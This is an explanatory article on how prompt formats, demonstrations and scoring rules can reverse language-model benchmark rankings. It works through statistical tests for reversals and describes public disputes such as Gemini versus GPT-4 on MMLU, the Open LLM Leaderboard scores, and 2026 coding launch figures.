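# How the prompting setup changes which language model looks better

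## How a model gets its score, and when a ranking is reversed

A language model is a program that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It writes text by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage of questions it gets right. Published tables rank models by score, and most readers assume that a higher score means a better model.

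The score also depends on decisions that the benchmark leaves open. One is the *prompting configuration*, which is everything in the text the model receives except the test question, including instructions, examples, system prompt and format. Another is the *scoring rule*, the procedure that turns a model's output, or its probabilities, into right or wrong. These choices, together with any tools or software around the model, make up the *harness*. Changing the harness often raises or lowers all models' scores together and leaves their order intact. Sometimes, though, model A beats model B under one configuration and loses to it under another on the same questions, which is called a *ranking reversal*. Finding out how often reversals happen, and to which models, requires experiments, but defining a reversal and telling it from luck is mostly arithmetic.

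### One question, four prompts

Take an invented question about plants. The plainest prompt contains an instruction, the question and its options:

```
Answer with the letter of the correct option.

Question: What do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
A. oxygen   B. carbon dioxide   C. nitrogen   D. helium
Answer:
```

This prompt is *zero-shot*, since the model gets the question with no worked examples. A *few-shot* prompt puts a few worked examples first. Each of them, question and answer together, is a *demonstration*, and the number in a label such as "5-shot" counts them. With two demonstrations the prompt becomes:

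```
Answer with the letter of the correct option.

Question: Which planet is closest to the Sun?
A. Venus   B. Mars   C. Mercury   D. Earth
Answer: C

Question: What is the chemical symbol for iron?
A. Fe   B. Ir   C. In   D. I
Answer: A

Question: What do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
A. oxygen   B. carbon dioxide   C. nitrogen   D. helium
Answer:
```

Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, point out that demonstrations, the worked examples in a prompt, do not train the model in the ordinary sense because its weights stay frozen. They say the examples show the model the answer format, the permitted labels and the kind of text to expect. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, add that demonstrations can help a base model, which is trained only to continue text and may fail to infer the task from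 a short prompt. Demonstrations can therefore raise a model's score by making the task clearer, without adding to its knowledge of the subject.

A *system prompt* is text placed before the user's message that sets the model's role and rules, often unseen by the user. Here it might describe the model as a careful science teacher and require it to answer with only one letter. *Chain of thought* is written reasoning that the model produces before its final answer. To get it, the tester might replace the instruction with "Reason step by step, then give the letter", and the model might write three sentences about photosynthesis before answering B. A system prompt that requires only one letter conflicts with an instruction to reason step by step, and models differ in which of the two they follow.

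### Reading the answer

One way to score the plant question is to let the model write and then use a small program, the parser, to search the text for an answer. If the parser cannot extract one, the output is a *parse failure*, and harnesses commonly count it as wrong. Dwivedi and Soni define the parser mathematically as a function that returns either a label or a failure symbol, which makes it explicit that the measured score depends on both the model and the parser. Their first parser, for a task of sorting news articles into four topics, went through the list of topics and returned the first one that occurred anywhere in the output. It would label "Business: oil and the world economy" as World if World came before Business in the list. They also capped outputs at 20 tokens, which is enough to name a topic but would cut off most chains of thought before any answer appeared.

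The other scoring method needs no generated text. The harness compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the options and takes the highest. In the *standard multiple-choice format*, the prompt shows the options with labels, and the harness compares the probabilities of the four letters after "Answer:". In the *cloze format*, the prompt shows no options. The harness attaches each answer text to the question in turn and takes the most probable text as the model's choice. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that the order of the options cannot matter under cloze scoring, because the model receives only one option at a time. An intermediate format lists the options but compares the probabilities of their full texts. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) shows all three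 formats for a single question from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark.

Scoring whole answer texts brings in a problem that single letters do not have. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens:

log P(answer | question) = Σ log P(token | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

Each term in the sum is zero or negative, so extra tokens can never raise the total, which favors short answers. Suppose the correct answer is "carbon dioxide", and a model gives it a log-probability of −2.1 but gives "oxygen" −1.5. Using the raw sums, the model chooses oxygen. Dividing each sum by the number of characters (14 and 6) gives −0.15 and −0.25, so the same model with the same probabilities chooses carbon dioxide. Qian and colleagues compare the raw sum, the division by characters, and a third variant, which subtracts the log-probability of the answer without the question so that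 a phrase doesn't score higher just because it is common.

Testers can easily switch among these rules. In lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source program, a suffix on the task's name selects lettered choice, cloze, free generation or chain of thought. Sometimes the rule depends on the type of model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of advanced mathematics, uses option probabilities for models with downloadable weights and parses generated text from closed models, whose probabilities outsiders cannot obtain. *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning in over 100 languages, uses cloze scoring for base models and generated answers for those tuned to follow instructions. Both choices are sensible, but a gap between models of different types then reflects differences in both ability and scoring rule. For open-ended answers, testers often use an *LLM judge*, a language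 model that decides whether another model's answer is right, and the judge can also favour one model over another.

### Four architectures

Some of the evidence concerns *architecture*, the design of the network, as distinct from its size, training data and later fine-tuning.

The most common design is the *dense transformer*, which uses all of its weights to process every token. A mechanism called attention lets it draw directly on every earlier token in the text, but as Waleffe and colleagues explain, this requires memory that grows with the length of the text.

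A *mixture-of-experts* model is usually a transformer in which some layers contain many parallel blocks, called experts. A small router sends each token to only a few experts, so the model has far more weights than it uses for any one token. The name qwen3-30b-a3b, for example, indicates roughly 30 billion weights in total and 3 billion active per token.

A *state-space model*, such as those in the well-known Mamba family, keeps a running summary of fixed size and updates it token by token. The computation per generated token therefore stays constant however long the text grows. But any information the model uses from a demonstration or a list of options must be kept in that summary, whereas attention can refer back to the original tokens.

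An *encoder-decoder* model has two networks. The encoder processes the whole input, and each token can use information from the tokens both before and after it. The decoder then generates the output using the encoder's result.

### What can reverse a ranking

Write the score of model m in configuration c as a sum:

s(m,c) = average + model effect(m) + configuration effect(c) + interaction(m,c) + sampling error

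The model effect is how far model m scores above or below the other models across all configurations. The configuration effect is how much easier or harder configuration c makes the test for every model. The interaction is the additional effect of pairing a particular model with a particular configuration. The sampling error comes from chance in which questions the test contains and which answers the model produces.

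Subtracting B's score from A's in the same configuration cancels the average and the configuration effect, because both are the same for the two models. This leaves the difference in model effects, which is the same in every configuration, plus the differences in interaction and in random error. Only these last two can change which model is ahead. For example, a prompt that lowers every model's score by 25 points turns 80 and 70 into 55 and 45, and A still leads by 10.

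An invented example has two models and two configurations:

| | Configuration 1 | Configuration 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 72 | 71 |
| Gap, A minus B | +10 | −12 | −1 |

The overall average score is 70.5. Model A averages half a point below it and model B half a point above. Configuration 1 raises scores by 4.5 points on average, and configuration 2 lowers them by 4.5. If these effects simply added up, B would lead by one point in both configurations. Each actual score differs from that sum by 5.5 points. This difference is the interaction, which raises A's score and lowers B's in configuration 1 and does the reverse in configuration 2. As a result, A's score minus B's is +10 points in configuration 1 and −12 in configuration 2. The 22-point difference between those two gaps is the *interaction contrast*.

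The gap is above its average of −1 in one column and below it in the other, in each case by half of that contrast, or 11 points. With two configurations, the order reverses when half the contrast is larger than the average gap, ignoring signs. A small interaction can therefore reverse the order of closely matched models, while a model with a 20-point average lead falls behind in one configuration only if the contrast is more than 40 points.

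An interaction can change the gap between two models without reversing their order. If B had scored 58 in configuration 2, A would lead by 10 points and then by 2, a contrast of 8 with no change of order. Interactions like this can vanish when the scale changes. Suppose A scores 97.3 and B 90 in one configuration, and A scores 80 and B 50 in another. The gap grows from 7.3 points to 30, so B seems to suffer badly, but A's odds of a right answer are four times B's in both configurations. *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, from a field with the same measurement problem, states the rule that a monotonic rescaling can remove an interaction whose lines do not cross on a graph, but not one whose lines cross. A reversal is therefore a more robust finding than a *collapse*, which is a fall in score to near chance or far below the same model's score in another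 configuration, because how dramatic a collapse looks depends partly on the scale.

The decomposition describes the four scores but doesn't identify their causes. Suppose A's knowledge is the same in both configurations, but in configuration 2 a quarter of its outputs are parse failures, spread evenly over right and wrong answers. Its score falls from 80 to 60, as in the table. The interaction in the scores is then real, but we can't infer from it which model knows more.

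Several recent papers use more elaborate versions of this sum. *Brittlebench* (2026) splits the variation in scores into question difficulty, sensitivity to the prompt and differences between repeated runs, and shows that this split is equivalent to a standard analysis of variance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which covers benchmarks with LLM judges, includes interactions among model, question and judge. The highest-order interaction cannot be separated from noise with a single run, so the study repeats every measurement three times. The paper also shows that adding questions does not reduce the interaction between model and judge. Similarly, running a hundred thousand questions in one prompt configuration gives a very precise score for that configuration but no information about how the score would change in another.

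Whether to treat differences between prompting setups as noise depends on what changes. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) counts two prompts as variants of one test only if they share the task, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring mode. Rewordings qualify, and an average over many of them has a clear meaning. By that standard, switching from lettered choice to cloze scoring, or from direct answers to chain of thought, creates a different test. When a ranking reverses between two different tests, both rankings may be correct.

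### Telling a reversal from luck

Chance can also produce crossed gaps, and its likely size is easy to compute. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). For two models with independent errors, the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting such figures for every comparison, with a 95% margin of 1.96 standard errors on either side. For the invented example they come to:

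| | Value | 200 questions | 100 questions | 100 questions, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in configuration 1 | +10 | ±8.4 | ±11.9 | ±8.5 |
| Gap in configuration 2 | −12 | ±9.2 | ±13.0 | ±9.2 |
| Interaction contrast | 22 | ±12.5 | ±17.7 | ±12.5 |

With 200 questions, both gaps are larger than their margins of error, so A is ahead in the first configuration and B in the second. With 100 questions, neither gap is larger than its margin, but the change in the gap from one configuration to the other still is. In that case, the configurations clearly affect the two models differently, but the data do not settle which model leads in either one.

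The last column shows the effect of pairing. Both models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. If in configuration 1 both models answer 65 of 100 questions correctly, A alone answers 15, B alone answers 5, and neither answers the remaining 15, only the 20 questions on which they differ provide information about the gap. Miller's formula subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' scores from the variance the gap would have without pairing. At a correlation of about 0.5, the value used for the last column, pairing reduces the variance about as much as doubling the number of questions. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives figures for HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems. For models near 50%, the gap must be 11 points to reach significance in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and between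 2 and 4 when pairing is combined with averaging over repeated answers.

Margins of error can also be too narrow when questions come in groups, such as ten about one passage, because grouped questions provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Miller found that on one reading test the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

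Medical statisticians have studied reversals for decades, because some treatments help one group of patients and harm another. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* uses the term *qualitative interaction* for a case where each of two treatments is superior in one subgroup. *Sex differences in cancer mechanisms* gives the null hypothesis that both differences have the same sign and the alternative that they have opposite signs. For two configurations fixed in advance, the usual test, by Gail and Simon, confirms a reversal at the 5% level if the gaps are in opposite directions and each exceeds 1.645 standard errors. This is slightly more lenient than requiring both gaps to exceed their 95% margins. The unpaired example with 100 questions narrowly fails even this test, with gaps of 1.644 and 1.81 standard errors. Tests of this kind have low power, so a failure to confirm a reversal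 is weak evidence that the order is stable.

*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against the common inference that the configuration matters because A beats B significantly in one configuration and not in the other. If A leads by 10 ± 8.4 points in one and trails by 4 ± 9.5 in the other, the second result is compatible with a 5-point lead for A. The investigator should test the interaction, meaning whether the gap between A and B differs between configurations. A claim of reversal also requires both gaps to be significant, in opposite directions.

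All of this assumes that the questions are a sample from some larger population. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. If both models answer deterministically, a reversal on 100 given questions is a fact about those 100. The margins in the table matter when someone wants to predict how the models would do on the next 100, which is nearly always the purpose of running a benchmark.

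### More than two models

Researchers usually summarize the agreement between two rankings of a whole table of models with a *rank correlation*, a number from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Spearman's rho uses the number of places d that each model moves between the rankings. For n models without ties, rho = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n²−1)).

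Let the first configuration rank four models A, B, C, D. Three other results show how the numbers behave:

| Second ranking | Pairs in opposite order (of 6) | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| A, B, D, C | 1 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| B, C, D, A | 3 | 0 | −0.2 |

The first two rows have the same coefficients, though only one of them changes the winner, so a rho of 0.8 is of little use for identifying the best model. With four models, it is also weak evidence of agreement: 4 of the 24 possible orders reach 0.8 or more, so a random shuffle does so one time in six. The coefficients also don't measure the gaps between scores. Four models within half a point of one another will change order through noise alone, and the correlation will be low although nothing of substance has changed. By contrast, Qian and colleagues found a tau of −0.6 for six models under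 two setups, which means that 12 of the 15 pairs changed order.

### Why the range grows with every configuration tried

Studies of many configurations often report the range from a model's best score to its worst. This range grows with the number of configurations even when none of them has any effect, because a new score can widen it but never narrow it. For independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected range is a known multiple of the standard deviation that depends on the number of draws. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives the integral and a table of values, and Minitab's *Unbiasing constants d2(), d3(), and d4()* supplies most of the multiples for sample sizes up to 50. The last column below applies these multiples to a model that has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly under every configuration and gets 200 new questions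 each time, so its scores have a standard deviation of 3.24 points.

| Configurations tried | Expected range, in standard deviations | Expected range, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.128 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 2.326 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 3.078 | 10.0 |
| 26 | 3.964 | 12.8 |
| 50 | 4.498 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 5.015 | 16.3 |

A range of 4 points across 2 configurations and a range of 15 points across 50 may therefore both be due to chance alone. Ranges from chance are smaller than these if every configuration uses the same questions, as is usual, because the selection of questions is then common to all configurations and only the randomness in the answers contributes.

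In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 models through 26 configurations on 3,679 questions. The score of the steadiest model, mixtral-8x7b, still varied by 18.5 points, which is more than noise can explain. According to the table, chance would produce a range of only about 3 points with that many questions, even if each configuration got new ones. Parupudi left less room for chance than that by keeping the questions fixed and removing randomness from the answers.

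The same mechanism makes reversals easier to find. If models A and B have exactly equal ability, and their errors are independent from one configuration to the next, the chance that each model wins one of two configurations fixed in advance, both by more than the 95% margin, is about 1 in 800. If a researcher tries 26 configurations and reports the most striking pair, the chance of finding such a reversal rises to 23%. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of configurations. For 26 configurations, this raises the gap required in each from 1.96 standard errors to about 3.1.

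## Published comparisons that changed with the setup

Most readers see benchmark scores in a company's announcement, in a table comparing the new model with its rivals. Four such comparisons drew public objections to how the testers had set them up. Three involve models that newer ones surpassed long ago. The fourth dates from September 2026.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4, December 2023

Google introduced Gemini Ultra as the first model to beat human experts on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. Its technical report, *Gemini* (Gemini Team, 2023), listed scores of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra, 89.8% for the experts and 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, the best earlier model. The two models' scores came from different setups. GPT-4's, which Google took from OpenAI, came from a 5-shot prompt, while Gemini Ultra wrote 32 chains of thought for each question. If enough of them agreed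 on an answer, Google counted that answer. Otherwise, it used the model's most probable answer without a chain of thought. Google set the agreement threshold using separate validation questions.

The same table also contains the figures for a matched comparison:

| MMLU score, % | 5-shot | 32 chains of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | 90.04 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 87.29 | 0.9 |
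| Gap, Gemini minus GPT-4 | −2.7 | +2.75 | |

The models' averages over the two columns differ by 0.03 points, so almost all of each gap comes from the interaction between model and setup. Luck in the choice of questions can't plausibly explain the gaps, because MMLU has about 14,000 test questions and each gap is more than three times its 95% margin of error, even without pairing results by question.

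However, GPT-4's 86.4 in the first column comes from OpenAI's own harness, while Google measured the 87.29 itself through OpenAI's public interface. When Google also ran GPT-4 without chains of thought, taking the most probable answer, it scored 84.2, against 84.0 for Gemini Ultra. On Google's measurements, the two models tie without chains of thought and Gemini leads with them, so the setup changes the gap but hardly reverses the ranking. The 2.2-point difference between the two companies' figures for GPT-4 without chains of thought is nearly as large as GPT-4's lead in the first column.

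Whichever figure is right, the headline lead of 3.6 points was too large. Gemini Ultra passed the human experts only with the sampled method, and with five demonstrations it scored six points below them. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) later cited Google's comparison as an example of the non-standard prompting that makes MMLU scores hard to compare.

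Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, replied within days. *Steering at the Frontier* (2023) describes how Microsoft researchers steered GPT-4 with Medprompt, a technique they had first designed for medical questions. Medprompt selects demonstrations that resemble the question at hand, adds chains of thought that the model has written for them, and takes a vote over several runs with the options shuffled. McKay's *Microsoft Shares New Prompting Techniques* reported that GPT-4 reached 90.10% with a modified version. That is 0.06 points above Gemini Ultra, or about eight questions, which is far too little to put either model ahead. The comparison is also not matched, since each company was reporting its preferred method on its preferred model. But the result showed that GPT-4 could gain nearly four points over its published score with no change to its weights.

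Such gains don't always carry over to newer models. OpenAI's o1-preview is trained to reason before it answers. A later study by Microsoft researchers, *From Medprompt to o1*, found that o1-preview without special prompting largely outperformed the GPT-4 series with Medprompt, and that adding demonstrations made o1-preview's results worse.

Google's report also contains a reversal that followed a change to the model's weights as well as the prompt. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, GPT-4 led Gemini Ultra by 95.3 to 87.8 with ten demonstrations. Google then trained Gemini Ultra for a hundred more steps on web extracts matching the benchmark's training set. With one demonstration, the retrained model scored 96.0 and GPT-4 scored 92.3. Google took the higher score as a sign that training data can easily sway this benchmark, and left it out of the main table.

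### LLaMA-65B and Falcon-40B, 2023

The Open LLM Leaderboard was a public ranking of downloadable models run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts them. In 2023 its users noticed that LLaMA-65B, from Meta, had a much lower MMLU score there than in Meta's own paper. Hugging Face investigated and published the results in Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*. Meta had adapted the code of MMLU's creators at Berkeley, whereas the leaderboard used EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness. Hugging Face ran eight models through both programs and through a third, Stanford's HELM. Five of the models show the pattern:

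| MMLU score, % | Berkeley | HELM | EleutherAI, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| Falcon-7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

Falcon-40B came first under EleutherAI's code and third under both Berkeley's and HELM's. It trailed LLaMA-65B by 7.8 points under Berkeley's code but led it by 3.9 under EleutherAI's, a swing of 11.7 points. Although the winner changed between HELM and EleutherAI, only 3 of the 28 pairs among the eight models changed order (Kendall's tau of 0.79).

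The weakest models moved in the opposite direction from the strongest. GPT-NeoX-20B scored about 25%, the level of guessing, under two of the programs and 8 points above that level under the third. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models shrank from 38 points to 19. A perfect copy of LLaMA-65B would have scored 48.8 with the leaderboard's program, and anyone who compared that with Meta's published figure would have concluded that the copy's training had gone wrong.

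All three programs normally put five demonstrations before each question, so the number of examples cannot be the cause. The rest of the prompt differed in small ways. EleutherAI's version lacked the opening line that names the subject, and it put the word "Choices" before the options. The programs differed more in how they scored the answer. Berkeley's version compared the probabilities of the four letters, HELM's required the model to output the correct letter, and EleutherAI's compared the probabilities of whole answers, letter and text together. Hugging Face regarded the scoring as the main difference, but it did not run one program's prompt with another's scoring rule, which would be necessary to separate the two effects.

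A user on Hugging Face's discussion forum traced the low LLaMA scores to a third possible cause, a fault in how the program split text into tokens for that family of models. The user reported that LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 once the fault was fixed, above the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-40B. The fix came in a later version of the whole program, so this test does not isolate the effect of the fault either. Analytics India Magazine reported that the researcher Yao Fu had also found LLaMA ahead of Falcon in a run with no special prompting.

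EleutherAI's volunteers rewrote their MMLU test to match the Berkeley version, and Hugging Face rescored the leaderboard with it. Agreeing on a common method settled the order, but Hugging Face did not claim the method was the best one. It pointed out that comparing only the four answer letters helps weak models, because a model whose most probable next word is "Zygote" can still get the point if it ranks the right letter above the other three.

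### "The Illusion of Thinking", June 2025

The third dispute was about a reported collapse in the accuracy of *reasoning models*, which are trained to write long chains of thought before answering. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested five of these models on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked each one.

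Shojaee and colleagues compared two of their reasoning models with versions that lacked the reasoning stage: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The versions without reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning versions did better on medium ones, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on large ones. The puzzles changed between these comparisons, so the change in order is not a ranking reversal. The fall to zero drew the attention, along with the finding that reasoning models wrote less as they neared it. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

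The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment largely written by Claude Opus, an Anthropic model. Lawsen made three objections, some of which held up better than others.

The first objection concerned output length. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution takes about 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13, but Apple had capped outputs at 64,000. Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point for the largest stacks and removed everything above 12 disks. But the models had begun to fail at 7 or 8 disks, where the answer needs fewer than 3,000 tokens. Lawsen therefore argued that models cut their answers short before reaching the limit, and cited one output that broke off with the words "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move typically came at about move 40 of the 255 that 8 disks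 require. If the models had only been cutting their answers short, the moves before the cut would have been correct.

Long answers can produce a collapse in another way, which Lawsen mentions but does not accept as a limit on what models can do. If each token is right with probability p and no error is ever corrected, a list of T tokens is perfect with probability p to the power T. For p = 99.9% and 10 tokens per move this gives:

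| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

A steady error rate can therefore produce a sudden drop in scores when only a perfect answer counts. This explanation fits only some of Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12, which would not be expected from a steady error rate. Shojaee and colleagues also reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of tokens. It still collapsed, at 8 disks. With randomness, it had solved 18% of the 8-disk puzzles and collapsed at 9.

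Lawsen's second objection was correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution, and Apple had marked the models wrong for not finding one. Shojaee and colleagues cut the puzzle to fewer than six pairs, but the collapse remained. Most models had already failed at three pairs, a solvable case that takes 11 moves, so neither the length limit nor the impossible cases can explain that failure.

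For the third objection, Lawsen asked the models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution, which has 32,767 moves, instead of a list of the moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen tested only the Tower of Hanoi, gave no exact scores, and acknowledged having run too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues replied that programs for these puzzles are well known and probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little about the ability to carry out steps. In their own experiments, putting the algorithm in the prompt did not help the models on the Tower of Hanoi or on a second puzzle, Checker Jumping.

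Both sides can be right, because writing out a list of moves and writing a program test different abilities. These models could state the method but could not reliably carry it out by hand over hundreds of steps. Much of the dispute was over which ability should be called "reasoning". Lawsen's test doesn't show whether reasoning models keep their lead over ordinary ones when both write programs, because it didn't compare them. Apple's paper compared reasoning and ordinary versions on math problems, allowing both the same number of tokens and letting the ordinary versions use theirs on repeated attempts. The two came out about level on MATH-500, but the reasoning versions stayed ahead on newer competition problems.

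### Coding scores in September 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each released a model and published its score on DeepSWE v1.1, a test of long programming tasks. In such a test the model works as an *agent*, meaning that a program lets it read files, run commands and try again. That program is part of the harness and supplies most of the prompt.

| Model | DeepSWE v1.1, % | What the company pages disclose |
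|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 75.4 | Reasoning effort set to "max" |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 74.1 | Best score at any effort |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 67.4 | Listed by OpenAI, with no setup for this test |

The first score is from Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* and the other two are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Meta's table doesn't include GPT-6 or Fable 5.1, and OpenAI's doesn't include Muse, so this ranking came from readers who combined the two tables, not from either company. In the newsletter article *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) warned that the launch figures did not come from one controlled experiment, and noted that OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1 exactly matched the one in Anthropic's documentation.

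Some of the setup may have been shared. Epoch AI, a research group, reported that every entry then on the public DeepSWE leaderboard used the same agent program, mini-SWE-agent, and ran the full set of tasks four times. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) reported that Meta had also used that program and had taken its rivals' scores from the leaderboard. If so, Muse's narrow lead over Anthropic's Opus 5, which scored 74.0 in Meta's table, comes from fairly similar setups. The leaderboard still had no entry for Muse on September 4. For GPT-6, OpenAI disclosed only that it had run its models in its research environment or through its public interface.

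The version of Muse Spark 1.3 with the top score was also not yet available to customers. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that this "max" version would follow later, and TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* explained that Meta was holding it back for more safety testing. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of models, gave the released version 61 on its general index. Fable 5.1, which was last on DeepSWE, came first with 65.7, and GPT-6 Astra had 61.2. The index covers much more than coding, and it tested a different version of Muse, so the contrast does not prove a reversal on DeepSWE, but it does make the launch scores a poor guide to which model is better overall.

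The companies' tables can be compared directly where they list the same older models. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Meta gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 46.7 and Opus 5 50.3, while OpenAI gives them 18.1 and 26.9. The order is the same in both tables, but the scores differ too much to combine across them. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, Meta prints two scores for each model, and the scoring rule alone changes the order. Opus 5 leads Muse 68.3 to 66.9 with credit for partly finished tasks, but Muse leads 32.0 to 31.4 when only finished tasks count. In *Lecture 12*, part of a course on training language models, Lambert advises treating a gap of about one point between two press releases as noise. Both OSWorld gaps are near that size, as is the 1.3-point gap between Muse and GPT-6 on DeepSWE.

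The 8-point gap between Muse and Fable 5.1 is harder to dismiss as chance, but a difference in harness could produce it. Marie cites researchers who raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 10.7 points by changing only the agent program around it. OpenAI's footnotes describe smaller adjustments of the same kind. On FrontierCode, another programming test, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra message asking for clean code and no needless test files. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.9 points higher than Fable 5.1 on the extended version of that test. OpenAI states that it did not optimize the message for the test, but it published no score without the message. In a security test, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% under the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and 11.5% at similar settings with fewer limits.

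A model's name doesn't always specify its setup. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of the same model with different safeguards. OpenAI reported Mythos scores under the name Fable for two tests and disclosed this in a footnote. It left Fable out of three scientific tests because Fable refused most of the questions.

### Why such cases cannot give a rate or a cause

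Public disputes show that the setup can decide a claim that companies advertise and customers act on. They cannot be used to estimate how often this happens, because people rarely write articles about two harnesses that agree. That estimate requires surveys of many configurations. The sample is also biased because a company picks the setup for its own model after seeing some results, and knows that setup far better than its rivals do. Lambert adds that laboratories rarely disclose which public benchmarks they tuned their models on.

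It is just as hard to tell what caused a difference in scores. Google changed the chains of thought, the number of samples and the rule for choosing an answer at the same time. Lambert's list of things that affect an agent's score also includes the software that runs the model, the hardware and the time limit. In one case, allowing three to five times as long raised a model's score by 6 to 15 points. Fuller disclosure would let outsiders see that two setups differ, but finding out which difference matters takes an experiment that changes one part and keeps the rest fixed.

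## Experiments on the number of examples in the prompt

An experimenter can change the number of examples in the prompt while keeping the models, questions and scoring rule fixed. If the ranking of two models then reverses by more than chance would explain, the cause must be the number or content of the examples. Several recent experiments have found such reversals, and a few have investigated why they happen.

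### Sorting news with up to eight demonstrations

Dwivedi and Soni tested five models on 200 news articles from the public AG News dataset. The models sorted each article into one of four topics: World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology. Each model was run with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples in the prompt and always chose the most probable next token.

They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the topic Business, precision (P) is the share of articles labeled Business that are business news, and recall (R) is the share of business articles that the model labeled Business. F1 is 2PR/(P+R), which is high only when both are high. For example, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 give an F1 of 0.72. Each score below is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the four topics, and a perfect score is 1.

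| Demonstrations | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 0.886 | 0.896 | 0.922 | 0.917 | 0.898 | 0.912 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.875 | 0.871 | 0.891 | 0.897 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.525 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.842 | 0.835 | 0.553 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.877 | 0.695 | 0.820 | 0.704 | 0.746 | 0.695 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.907 | 0.757 | 0.635 | 0.715 | 0.785 | 0.781 |

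Llama 3.3 70B comes first with no demonstrations and last with two. Llama 3.1 8B, which has about a ninth as many weights, goes from last place to third and back to last. It beats both of the larger Llama models with one to five demonstrations and loses to both with none or eight. Between zero and two demonstrations, six of the ten pairs of models change order, for a Kendall's tau of −0.2. (The 70B scores come from a corrected parser, since the original one missed many of that model's answers.)

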